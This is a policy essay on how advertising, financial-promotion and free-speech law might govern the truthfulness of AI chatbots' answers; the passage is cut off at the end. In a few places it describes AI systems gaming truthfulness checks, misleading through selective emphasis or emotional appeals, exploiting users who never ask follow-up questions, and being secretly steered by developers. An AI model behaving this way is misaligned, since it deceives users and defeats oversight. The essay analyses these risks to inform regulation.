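The closest proposal to an evidence rule for AI systems' answers themselves is the ban on negligent falsehoods from Evans and colleagues. Like the FTC's rule, it applies whether or not anyone meant to deceive. But the FTC requires a company to show the evidence it held when it made the claim. Under the proposed ban, an answer could be acceptable without evidence on file if a competent present-day system would have judged it likely enough to be true.

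Evans and colleagues considered requiring honesty instead, so that a system says only what it believes. But it is hard to establish what an AI system believes, or what it means for one to believe something. An honesty rule could also create a perverse incentive. If developers reward a sales chatbot for recommending a supplement and penalise it for saying things it doesn't believe, training might produce a system that believes the supplement works.

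They suggest two kinds of institution to enforce the standard. Certification bodies would assess whether a system is reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies would judge particular statements when someone challenges them. Either industry or government could set these up, and the minimum standard could rise as systems improve. A certificate might not be conclusive in the United States, since under the FTC's 1984 statement, approval from an industry's own regulator does not automatically protect an advertiser.

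According to the proposal, political interests could capture these bodies and use them for propaganda or censorship, and official judgements could entrench today's mistakes. To reduce these risks, it would aim the rules at egregious untruths, let systems put forward unconventional theories, and avoid tying adjudicators too closely to their earlier decisions. These precautions seem sensible, but they would also let many ordinary errors through.

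In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that companies that provide language models should have a legal duty to make them more truthful. Their main concern is what they call careless speech, meaning plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may do little harm, but they expect the accumulation to damage science, education and public debate. They find only limited duties of truth in existing EU law, mostly confined to particular sectors, and propose a broader one. Companies would have to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes, but they would not necessarily have to produce evidence for any given answer.

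Under any truthfulness standard, adjudicators can only check whether a statement seems true given the evidence and methods they have. Developers who train a system to pass those checks may therefore produce one that seems right to adjudicators even when it is wrong. This problem will matter most on subjects that adjudicators understand poorly.

A standard for explicit statements could also lead to deception by other means. If misleading people raises a sales chatbot's revenue and the standard stops it from telling them falsehoods, training may push it towards anecdotes, emotional appeals or selective emphasis. People who know that the chatbot is certified as truthful may be less on their guard against these tactics. The standard could then leave them worse off, although nobody has shown that this would usually happen.

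Even a cautious answer can mislead. Suppose a chatbot known to be well informed about medicines says, "I'm not sure this drug is safe, although most doctors prescribe it." Both statements may be true, but a patient could easily conclude that the chatbot has found a danger that doctors have missed.

Evans and colleagues' proposal partly answers these objections, because people can question a truthful system further. They could ask whether it left out anything that would change their mind, and it would have to reply truthfully. This is more promising for professional testers than for ordinary users, who may not think to ask. A system that knew its users well might even learn which ones never ask. The proposal also treats truthfulness as a first target, and later standards could consider honesty, motive or harm.

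Advertising law already requires companies to have evidence even for claims they only imply. Applying the same rule to chatbots would address much of the objection that accurate answers can mislead. But it is hard to decide what a chatbot's answer implied. When thousands of people have seen an advertisement, the FTC can survey consumers to find out whether a significant minority took a certain claim from it. A chatbot's answer may have had only one reader, who understood it in the context of the earlier conversation.

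### What a chatbot could hold as evidence

The FTC expects a company to "possess and rely upon" a reasonable basis for its claims. A language model's training data is a poor candidate for that basis. It may well include good clinical trials, but developers usually can't say which documents led the model to write a particular sentence, so a regulator would have nothing specific to examine.

A more workable approach is for the system to find supporting documents before the user sees the answer. It could search first and write from what it finds, or draft an answer and then check each claim against sources. Either way, the company would hold the evidence before making the claim, if only by a few seconds. It could keep a dated record of the question, the answer and the passages that supported it, and give regulators a sample on request. (Whether the passages really support the answer is a separate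 problem, which researchers have measured.)

One supporting document is often not enough, as the POM case shows. If someone had asked a chatbot in 2008 whether pomegranate juice clears your arteries, it could have found the small study with the 30% figure, published in a scientific journal in 2004, quoted it accurately, and still given a false picture of the research. Even a thorough search would have missed the largest trial, because POM delayed its publication until 2009. A chatbot company will often know less than the manufacturer about the evidence against a product, so a fair rule would have to judge the company by what it could have found.

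The POM ruling also suggests a better answer that limits the claim to what the evidence supports. The chatbot could say that a study of 19 people found less plaque in those who drank the juice, but that the study was too small to settle the question. An advertiser has little desire to say this, but a chatbot company usually doesn't sell the juice, and its system can adjust the strength of each claim to the available evidence. This is an advantage over an approved list, which would probably have no entry for pomegranate juice.

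Companies could also hold evidence about their systems rather than about each answer. If testers draw 1,000 real questions about common medicines at random and find that the chatbot answered 950 of them correctly, its accuracy on such questions is probably between about 94% and 96%. For a low-stakes subject, such as which herbs can replace basil, a good test result might be a reasonable basis for answering. It would not be a reasonable basis for stating a maximum dose, because an average accuracy of 95% does not protect the patient who gets a wrong answer, and looking up the approved figure is easy. This kind of graded rule follows naturally from the FTC's six factors, although somebody would have to decide in advance which questions belong in which grade. To avoid Workado's mistake, the company would also need tests that match the questions people really ask.

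Cost may limit the approach more than any legal definition. An advertiser picks a few claims and can spread the cost of a trial over years of sales. A chatbot company has to handle whatever people ask and may make a particular claim only once. It can use published research, but for many questions there is none that applies. In Corts's model, a company stays silent if testing a claim costs more than the claim is likely to earn and the penalties are high enough to deter it from making the claim untested. If an answer earns one cent and a proper check costs two, a strict evidence rule would lead the company to decline the question or qualify its answer so heavily that it is of little use.

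## The case for an accountable approver: UK financial promotions

A chatbot company that checked every answer with equal care would spend most of its checking budget on answers that were already fine. British financial law lets the firm that takes responsibility for a message decide how much checking the message needs. The firm faces the consequences if it chooses badly, so it has a reason to check most carefully where mistakes would be most serious.

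### What section 21 covers

*Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 21* (2000) bars an unauthorised business from communicating a financial promotion unless an authorised firm approves it or an exemption applies. The Treasury decides which investments and activities the rule covers. A leaflet explaining what a bond is would normally fall outside the rule, but "Earn 8% a year with our bond, offer ends Friday" is plainly an inducement to invest.

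Under section 21 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, communicating includes causing someone else to communicate, so a company can't avoid the law by paying a presenter to read its script. A message from abroad counts if it can have an effect in the UK. The official notes to the Act explain that the section reflects changing technologies, which had blurred the line between advertisements and unsolicited calls.

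It is less clear when a chatbot's answer counts as an inducement, but the answer would look much more like one if a fund manager paid for each customer the chatbot referred.

One group of exemptions lets companies market certain investments to wealthy or "sophisticated" people without following the FCA's rules. People can certify for themselves that they qualify, and the FCA says many do so wrongly. It wants Parliament to end self-certification and make firms verify who qualifies. A chatbot that relied on users to describe their own wealth would have the same weakness.

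An unauthorised person who breaches section 21 commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. They have a defence if they took all reasonable precautions, or reasonably believed that an authorised firm had prepared or approved the content. Customers can usually get out of the resulting agreement and recover their money. An authorised firm that issues a misleading promotion doesn't commit this offence, but the FCA can fine it or restrict its business.

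### What an approver has to check

The approver must confirm that the promotion is fair, clear and not misleading. The FCA's detailed rules require it to be accurate, to give a fair and prominent indication of the risks wherever it stresses benefits, and to be understandable to the average member of its likely audience. The FCA also expects approvers to check whether the facts support the promotion's claims. If a property lender advertises a return of 8% a year, the approver should ask what borrowers pay and how much goes on charges, because investors can't receive 8% from loans that earn 7%. The approver therefore needs evidence, although nobody outside the approving firm has to see it before the promotion is published.

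For many high-risk investments, the FCA also prescribes a risk warning that begins, "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest." Firms that sell contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements, must state what percentage of their retail customers' accounts lose money. Prescribed text is the easiest part of the regime to apply to AI, because ordinary software can add the warning to an answer without passing it through the language model, which might reword it.

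The approver's work continues after publication. The FCA's *Financial promotions data 2024* (2025) says approvers must take reasonable steps to monitor whether promotions still comply, and should ask their clients about complaints. For cryptoassets and some other high-risk products, approvers must also tell the FCA whenever they approve, amend or withdraw a promotion. The FCA praises one approver for using software that detects changes to its clients' websites, so it can check whether the public still sees the version it approved.

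### The gateway for approvers

Until February 2024, almost any authorised firm could approve another company's promotion, even for a product it knew little about. Firms now need specific permission from the FCA to approve promotions for unauthorised companies outside their own group. They must show that they have the necessary expertise, systems and controls, and must report to the FCA every six months.

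The FCA released figures on this gateway in October 2025, in response to a freedom of information request:

| Applications for permission to approve | Initial window (November 2023 to February 2024) | Since 7 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 107 | 27 |
| Approved | 75 | 17 |
| Rejected | 1 | not given |
| Withdrawn | 30 | not given |
| Still under assessment | 1 | not given |

The single rejection probably makes the gateway look more lenient than it was. Firms often withdraw an application when they expect a regulator to refuse it, though some of these 30 may have decided the business wasn't worth the trouble.

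The FCA had not cancelled any firm's permission, which could mean that it had chosen good approvers or that it had not yet caught the bad ones. It can use milder measures, such as restrictions on communicating or approving promotions. In 2024, 18 firms agreed to such restrictions and the FCA imposed them on two more. It also got authorised firms to amend or withdraw nearly 20,000 promotions that year, but that total includes firms' own promotions, so it is a poor measure of how well approvers performed.

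Applied to AI, the gateway could let the FCA regulate a small number of approvers instead of every company with a chatbot. The FCA would have to judge whether an approver understood both language models and investments, and few firms may currently have expertise in both.

### Sign-off at American brokerages

The United States has a similar rule for brokerages, but the person who signs off works for the firm. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, requires a qualified supervisor called a registered principal to approve most retail communications before use. Under Rule 2210, a written message is a retail communication if it goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, and one that goes only to institutional investors is an institutional communication. Firms can supervise these last two kinds without approving each message first. All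 three must be fair and balanced, with no false, exaggerated or misleading claims.

FINRA's May 2024 guidance puts chatbot messages in the same categories, depending on their nature and number of recipients, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra clarifies guidelines around AI, chatbot communications* (2024). Counting recipients makes sense for a newsletter, but a chatbot may discuss the same fund with 10,000 customers and never send the same paragraph to 26 of them. It is then unclear whether the firm has sent one retail communication or 10,000 pieces of correspondence.

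If each answer did need approval, the labour would be prohibitive. A principal who spent two minutes on each of 10,000 answers a day would need about 333 hours of staff time daily, equal to about 42 people working eight-hour days. Customers would also have to wait for their replies.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed dropping the universal requirement for prior approval, partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. Firms would decide which retail communications need approval first, based on factors such as the product's complexity and whether the message recommends anything. They would have to train their staff, monitor what goes out and keep evidence that they had done so. When setting rules for AI-generated messages, a firm could consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the tool. FINRA took comments until September 2026, and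 any change would need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The notice also contains some of the best available evidence on what sign-off achieves, because a principal must approve a communication before the firm files it with FINRA. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had to file after first use, and found that 10% did not fully comply with the rules. Among 1,295 filings from firms in their first year, 69% did not fully comply. Communications therefore often break the rules even after a qualified person has approved them, especially at firms with little experience. Some of the violations were technical, so the figures don't show how many messages would have misled investors. FINRA proposes to keep advance filing for new firms, and to start the year of review at a firm's first filing because many firms wait months before submitting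 anything.

An AI company entering finance would probably resemble one of those new firms, so regulators have reason to examine its early answers closely, even if they later rely on the company's own controls.

### Targeted support

Full financial advice in Britain is tailored to the individual, and only about 9% of adults receive it. Since April 2026, firms with the right permission have been able to offer a cheaper service called targeted support. The firm defines a group of customers with common characteristics, prepares a suggestion that should suit that group, and offers it to customers who belong to it.

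For example, a bank might define a group of customers who have more than £20,000 in cash, no expensive debts and no plans to spend the money within five years. It could prepare a suggestion that they consider investing part of the cash in a diversified fund. When a customer asks what to do with her savings, the bank checks that she fits the description, gives her the suggestion, and explains that it has not assessed all her circumstances.

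Targeted support lies between fixed text and personal advice. The firm can review each suggestion before anyone receives it, as with an advertisement, but different customers receive different suggestions. A bank that divides its customers into 40 groups and writes one suggestion for each has 40 texts to review, however many customers it serves.

A chatbot could sort customers into groups by asking about their debts and plans in ordinary conversation, then pass the answers to conventional software that selects the suggestion. The language model would not write the recommendation, so the main remaining danger would be putting someone in the wrong group. If a customer mentions that she expects to lose her job next month, the system has to recognise that she may need the cash. This is still difficult, but testers can check it against a list of groups much more easily than they can check open-ended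 advice.

The drawback is that two customers with quite different lives may get the same suggestion. Mills reports that regulated firms complain they can't match the personal recommendations of general-purpose chatbots, which aren't subject to equivalent obligations. He suggests that the FCA might later let firms use AI for more individual support if the risk of error falls.

### What British authorities have said about chatbots

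The FCA relies on its existing rules for AI and does not plan extra ones. In its March 2026 report on the limits of its remit, the FCA said that people who use general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT or Claude for financial decisions "aren't receiving regulated advice". They therefore have no access to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints, or to the compensation scheme that pays out when firms fail. A chatbot built specifically to give financial advice probably does need authorisation. The distinction depends on what the company built the system to do, even though a general-purpose chatbot may give much the same answer.

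Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's reading of the law in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, arguing that its conclusion about advice "deserves serious scrutiny". Even if the FCA is right about advice, some answers could still be promotions, because the law treats the two separately.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities' wait-and-see approach to AI. Peers later challenged the FCA over whether platforms such as ChatGPT should be regulated, Hughes (2026) reported in September in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*. By then, Mills had recommended that the FCA examine, within three to six months, general-purpose models outside its remit, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*.

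The FCA responded modestly in October. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports a speech by Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, who said the regulator was working on six of Mills's seven recommendations. Rusu asked providers of general-purpose chatbots for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" but set no deadline. Three days later, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) quoted Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, as saying the regulator would not seek new legislation.

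People do seem to need the information a disclaimer would give them. In an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. In a larger survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% correctly said they would have no formal route to recourse after advice from a general-purpose AI tool. A good disclaimer might correct both misunderstandings, but it would not make the AI's answer more accurate or compensate anyone who lost money by following it.

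### Making one firm pay for mistakes

The strongest argument for an accountable approver is that regulators don't have to predict what an AI system will say. An approved list has no entry for a new product, and an evidence rule needs someone to decide what evidence is sufficient for each kind of claim. If one firm is liable for bad answers, it can make these judgements itself and revise them as it learns. It also has a reason to care about false impressions, because customers who lose money can complain whether they were misled by accurate statements or false ones.

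Suppose a firm's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a year, and 500 of them mislead customers, who lose an average of £200 each. If the firm compensates everyone, it pays £100,000. A checking system that costs £30,000 and prevents half the errors would save it £50,000 in compensation, so it buys the system without a regulator telling it to. A system that costs £80,000 and does the same would not be worth buying. The firm could instead stop the chatbot from answering the questions that cause most of the losses.

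This reasoning fails if customers don't notice the errors. If only one in ten customers claims compensation, the firm pays £10,000 a year, and the £30,000 system would save it £5,000. Investment losses are particularly hard to trace to an error, because whether an investment gains or loses money doesn't reliably show whether it was sensible. The regulator would have to inspect samples of conversations, order compensation for people who had not complained, or impose fines large enough to make up for the errors nobody found.

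British law also makes firms compensate customers mainly for carelessness, rather than for every error. A customer can sue a firm for losses caused by a breach of many FCA rules, but has no such claim over a misleading promotion if the firm took reasonable steps to make it fair and clear. This may be sensible, since few firms would approve anything if they had to compensate customers for every mistake. But somebody still has to decide what counts as reasonable care for a chatbot, and an evidence rule raises much the same question.

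The firm must also be able to pay compensation. London Capital & Finance, an authorised firm that promoted its own high-risk bonds, collapsed in 2019 after about 11,600 people had invested £237 million, and taxpayers funded much of the compensation. The gateway would not have stopped those promotions, because authorised firms don't need the new permission to issue their own. An approver for a popular chatbot could face thousands of compensation claims at once if the underlying model had a systematic fault, so regulators would probably want it to hold insurance or capital in proportion to the number of users.

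Approvers earn fees from the companies whose promotions they judge, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Mills also warns that firms racing to adopt AI might treat penalties as a cost of doing business. He considers Britain's Senior Managers Regime a partial remedy, because it makes named executives personally accountable for taking reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area. An executive who could lose their career may be more cautious than a company that expects to pay a fine out of profits.

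### Approving sentences that do not exist yet

The FCA commends website software that looks for differences from an approved version. That software would be useless for a chatbot, because a chatbot has no fixed text and every new answer would be different.

The FCA's ban on approving promotions made in interactive dialogue may rule out third-party approval of a chatbot's promotions altogether. An unauthorised start-up with an investment chatbot would then have to become authorised or have an authorised firm run the chatbot as its own. Either way, the authorised firm would not need to sign off each sentence in advance, but it would be responsible for all of them. The FCA says firms remain responsible for AI services that third parties supply, so this would include sentences produced by a model rented from another company.

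If the FCA did allow approval of a chatbot, the approver would have to approve the conditions under which it operates, which might include the subjects it may discuss, the documents it draws on and the version of the model. The approver would test the system with realistic conversations before release and sample real ones afterwards. The approver would also need the power to switch the system off and a contract that prevents the developer from replacing the model without new tests. FINRA already accepts that generative AI tools can form part of a firm's supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors them.

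Testing a chatbot can't support the confirmation that an approver now gives. Suppose testers run 3,000 conversations and find no seriously misleading answer. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. If the chatbot then has 200,000 similar conversations, up to 200 might contain such an answer, and the rate could be higher if real customers ask different questions from the testers. The British standard requires every promotion to be fair, clear and not misleading, with no permitted error rate, so an approver could not truthfully confirm in advance that all the answers will comply. It could only judge, much as an insurer does, that failures will be rare enough to be worth paying for.

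Under UK law, an authorised firm, called the principal, can take responsibility for what an unauthorised business says and does as its appointed representative. The principal is supposed to choose its representatives carefully, supervise them and deal with the consequences when they get things wrong, but it doesn't check every sentence before they say it to a customer. That makes this arrangement a closer model for a chatbot than the approval of advertisements.

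The appointed representative regime is a part of the system that the FCA considers weak. The FCA has limited power to examine whether a firm is fit to be a principal, and some customers can't take their complaints to the Ombudsman. In February 2026 the Treasury consulted on requiring new principals to obtain permission and on extending the Ombudsman's coverage to some harms for which principals are not liable. A version for AI would need both measures from the start, because a chatbot can speak to far more customers than a human representative before anyone notices a fault.

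Supervision would be easier in one respect, since a firm can record every conversation and rerun old questions whenever the model changes. A bank could reasonably accept responsibility for a chatbot that discusses the bank's own savings accounts and a few funds. It is much harder to see who, other than the company that built it, would accept responsibility for everything a general-purpose chatbot might say about money. That company has little reason to volunteer while the law lets its chatbot answer the same questions without an approver.

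## The case for leaving answers free and acting on harm afterwards

Many free-speech advocates think the law should keep letting general-purpose chatbots answer questions without prior approval. In the United States they rely on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to restrict speech in most circumstances, and on a long-standing distrust of letting officials decide what is true. Other newspapers can correct a newspaper's mistake, but if a regulator mistakenly forbids a true claim, nobody it regulates can lawfully make that claim.

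Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, point out that people who distrust one chatbot can ask another the same question. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, stress that users have their own constitutional right to receive information, even if the government considers it false.

These groups accept that the government can punish some falsehoods. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals because a statement does not lose constitutional protection just by being false. Fraud and defamation are different because the falsehood causes a specific harm that the victim can prove in court. Free-speech advocates want the law on chatbots to work the same way.

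American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping speech before anyone has heard it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said a state could make cinemas submit films to a censor only if the censor had to justify a ban and a court could review it quickly. Even informal pressure can count as prior restraint. In 1963, the Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that merely "advised" distributors which books were objectionable, because police visits followed and the distributors stopped selling the books. A compulsory register of claims for chatbots would look a lot like film censorship.

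A rule requiring evidence for claims raises a related problem, because it makes speakers justify what they say. The Supreme Court warned in 1958 that people who must prove their speech is lawful will avoid some lawful speech too. The FTC requires advertisers to justify their claims, which it can do because advertising has weaker First Amendment protection.

### How far the government can restrict advertising

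The main test for commercial speech comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use more electricity. A court asks four questions:

1. Is the advertised activity lawful, and is the speech free of misleading claims? If not, the government can ban it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting the speech?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
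4. Does the restriction go further than necessary?

New York had a good reason to save energy, and the ban probably helped. The ban failed on the fourth question because it also stopped the utility from advertising efficient devices such as heat pumps. In a footnote, the Court said that the usual rule against prior restraint may not apply to commercial speech. This helps explain how the FDA can require advance approval of some food claims.

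*Pearson v. Shalala* (1999) was the first of two later cases that narrowed the FDA's control over health claims. Sellers of dietary supplements wanted to make four such claims, including one that omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of heart disease. The FDA refused because it saw no significant scientific agreement. A federal appeals court ruled that the agency first had to consider whether a disclaimer, such as a note that the evidence was inconclusive, would prevent people from being misled. The FDA could still ban a claim if the evidence against it outweighed the evidence for it, or if the agency could show that a disclaimer wouldn't work. The agency began tolerating qualified health claims on food labels after this ruling.

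In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), an appeals court threw out, by two votes to one, the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a salesman for the narcolepsy drug Xyrem. A doctor working with investigators had recorded him promoting it for conditions the FDA had not approved, including insomnia and fibromyalgia, and a jury had convicted him of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug. The majority reasoned that because doctors could lawfully prescribe Xyrem for those conditions, the government could not make it a crime simply to promote such a use truthfully. The decision binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and it doesn't protect misleading promotion.

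So even when a company is selling the product, American courts tend to prefer a true claim with a qualification to no claim. A compulsory list of permitted answers for companies that don't sell drugs would probably face strict scrutiny, which is much harder to pass than the *Central Hudson* test. The government would have to show a compelling reason for the list and that no less restrictive measure would work.

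### Whether an answer is more like a book or a sales pitch

Szóka and colleagues discuss two cases about health books that show the limits of the FTC's power over claims. In one, Rodale Press advertised that readers of its *Health Finder* would find the answer to any health problem. In 1967 the FTC ruled that the advertising was deceptive, and said it was not judging the truth of anything in the book. An appeals court set the order aside the following year because the FTC had changed its theory of the case without giving Rodale fair notice, so the FTC's ruling is a weak precedent.

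Agora Financial sold a guide to reversing type 2 diabetes. The FTC wanted a court to decide whether competent and reliable scientific evidence supported the guide's medical claims. In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), the court declined because Agora was selling a book and had no commercial interest in any treatment the book recommended. But the court objected to two statements in the advertising. Agora had said that its method had nothing to do with changing your diet, although part of the method was entirely about diet. It had also said that the method was scientifically proven to work in 28 days, when no one had tested it.

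POM Wonderful needed a clinical trial before it could say that its juice protects the heart. If an author with no stake in any juice company had made the same claim in a book, the FTC probably could not have acted against the claim, as long as advertisements for the book described it honestly.

A chatbot's answer about pomegranates is closer to a book than to commercial speech. Charging for subscriptions doesn't change that, because publishers charge for books too.

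A chatbot's answer can come closer to advertising, though. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a condom manufacturer's pamphlets were commercial speech because they were advertisements, they mentioned a product and the manufacturer had an economic motive, though no one of these features was enough alone. If someone asks what helps with heartburn, a general-purpose chatbot that names an antacid is giving information, but when a pharmacy's chatbot recommends the pharmacy's own antacid and shows a button to buy it, the answer has all three features. If a general-purpose chatbot recommends the antacid because the manufacturer secretly pays for referrals, Szóka and colleagues accept that the FTC may treat this as deceptive, just as it expects search engines to label paid results.

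### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

In July 2026 the FTC proposed going further with its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which concerns companies that deliberately steer their systems away from the accurate answers users expect. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that both sitting commissioners voted for it.

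The FTC bases its argument on the companies' own marketing. OpenAI says it is working to make its systems more reliable, Anthropic calls its chatbot Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI calls Grok "truth-seeking". The FTC thinks such statements, along with the obvious purpose of the products, lead people to believe that a chatbot will try to give the best answer it can. A developer who secretly trains the chatbot to do something else misleads users about something that matters. The FTC's example is a developer who alters answers to factual questions to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".

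The theory has limits. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would not treat hallucinations caused by technical limitations as deceptive, although it could still act against a company that misrepresents how often they happen. Users can also ask for something other than accuracy. A passage quoted in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* gives entertainment as an example.

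A company can avoid liability by making clear to users that it is, in the words of the FTC's summary, "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". A line in the terms of service is not enough. The further the system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when the federal law it enforces overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI output, and the FTC singled out Colorado's. Colorado's original AI law required companies to guard against discrimination by systems that helped decide who got jobs, loans, housing and similar opportunities. The state replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower version that takes effect in January 2027, but the FTC says the new law raises many of the same concerns. It predicts that companies facing liability for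 discriminatory results will make their systems less accurate and hide the change. The FTC says that complying with a state law does not excuse deceiving people, and that federal law overrides a state law that requires deception.

The public could comment until 31 July. At the end of August the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC reads existing law, and courts could disagree.

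### Objections from civil liberties and consumer groups

Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC can't enforce a promise of accuracy about public affairs without deciding what is accurate. In 2004 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced", because he saw no way to investigate without evaluating the news. Encyclopedias promised impartiality for a century, and the FTC did not challenge them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said it is not the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased".

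The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners also dispute that there is an accurate system for developers to tamper with. A language model is not much use for answering questions after its initial training, so developers have to teach it how to respond, partly by collecting people's preferences between possible answers, and this involves judgement throughout. A single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but the groups say that calling the whole model accurate makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate. The law firm ZwillGen makes much the same objection.

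This objection seems strongest for summaries of political history and weakest for questions such as the maximum dose of paracetamol. The FTC's example still partly holds, because a developer can know that it is altering a fact even if its system had no neutral starting point.

The disclosure raises a separate problem, because courts let the government require businesses to publish uncontroversial facts but rarely let it make them take a position in a dispute. Under the FTC's proposal, a developer that thinks its choices make answers better might have to tell users that those choices make answers worse. The three digital-rights groups suggest alternatives that courts might accept, such as having companies publish the standing instructions they give their systems or use test results to support the claims they choose to make in advertising.

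The evidence about what users expect is also thin. The FTC says people accept AI output without further checking more than 90% of the time, a figure from an Anthropic study in which 8.7% of users checked facts and claims that mattered. As Szóka and colleagues say, this shows that people don't check, perhaps because they are busy. It doesn't show what they believe about how the company designed the system.

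The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that the FTC's position on Colorado confuses speech with conduct. The ACLU (2026) agrees that developers' choices about what a chatbot says are protected speech, but argues that using AI to decide who gets a job or a flat is not, and that the law has long regulated such decisions. It adds that the FTC has no evidence that people expect AI systems to ignore discrimination law. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. For instance, removing bias from a tool that ranks job applicants partly by how aggressively they look for work can make it both fairer and better at finding qualified people.

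### The best defence of the proposal

The FTC's best answer is that it would police what companies lead people to believe about chatbots, not what the chatbots say. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, reads the legal analysis this way despite disliking the proposal. A company could give its chatbot any politics it wanted, as long as it didn't say or imply otherwise. Hidden steering is also hard for users to detect, so competition may not correct it. Someone who compares three chatbots will notice that they disagree but won't know which developer has tampered with the answer, or whether all three have.

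This defence works well when a company has made a specific promise. If a developer advertises that it never alters medical facts for commercial reasons, and internal documents show that it does, the FTC could use those documents to prove its case without ruling on any medical controversy. The defence works less well when the FTC infers the promise from the sale of a chatbot alone. Moriarty notes that the FTC once refused to treat pure silence as deception, because that would expand the concept "virtually without limits".

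The Colorado argument is even weaker. If disclosure cures the deception, a company can obey Colorado's law, tell its users that it does so, and satisfy the FTC, so the state law would not force anyone to deceive.

### What this means for a chatbot limited to approved claims

A developer that restricts a chatbot to approved claims deliberately steers it, sometimes away from the most accurate answer. Suppose a chatbot may discuss drugs only in terms of their FDA labelling, and a user asks whether a cheap old drug helps with a condition it isn't approved for. Good trials have shown that it does, and the underlying model would have given that answer, but the restricted chatbot declines to answer or mentions only the approved uses.

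Under the FTC's proposal, the developer's risk would depend on what the user had reason to expect. A notice beside the answer would probably be enough: "This assistant uses only FDA-approved labelling, which may leave out good evidence about other uses." Such a notice also avoids most of the compelled-speech objection, since the company would be disclosing a source rather than an ideology. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot that silently switched to approved text whenever someone mentioned medicine would face more risk, because users would think they were still getting the chatbot's best answer.

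The wording of refusals would also matter. If a chatbot says "There is no evidence that this works" when it only lacks an approved claim on the question, the statement could be false, and a user might give up a useful treatment because of it.

The ACLU and TechFreedom maintain that developers' decisions about what their systems say are editorial choices protected as free speech. If so, a company that chooses to limit its chatbot to approved claims is exercising that freedom, but a government order requiring every company to do the same raises a constitutional problem.

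### Truthfulness as a condition of government contracts

The government has more freedom when it is the customer. In June 2026 it proposed a clause for federal technology contracts, quoted by Szóka and colleagues, under which a language model "must be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". The model would have to be neutral and nonpartisan, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The contractor could not intentionally build partisan judgements into the model's output. The proposal was still pending at the end of July.

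The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners concede that an earlier order on federal purchases of AI, which singled out ideas such as "systemic racism" for disapproval, may well be constitutional when applied to the government's own purchases. Contracts may therefore be the easiest way for American officials to set a standard of accuracy. A health agency could probably go further and buy a chatbot that answers patients only from approved labelling.

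No supplier can meet the clause as drafted, because every current language model makes some factual errors. A workable contract would need to specify which questions the agency will test, how many errors it will accept and who decides the right answers.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech at all

All these constitutional arguments assume that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, and at least one court has doubted that. After a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had talked to for months. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. In May 2025 the judge refused, saying she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words a language model strings together should count as speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment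 Protects AI* (2026) notes that the case later settled, so no higher court reviewed the point.

The ACLU cites two other federal rulings, from California and Hawaii, that protect AI-generated political speech. But those cases involved people who used AI to make satire and wanted to publish it. In the Florida case, no person had chosen the words. A developer can reply that it chose the training and the instructions, much as a newspaper's owner chooses its editors. That reply is more convincing for a policy the developer wrote down, such as refusing to produce gore, than for a wrong dose it would have prevented if it could.

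If courts decide that unintended errors aren't anyone's speech, regulators could treat them like defects in other products and set accuracy standards. But courts could still strike down a rule that removed whole subjects from chatbots, because users have their own right to receive information.

### Advice from professionals after *Chiles*

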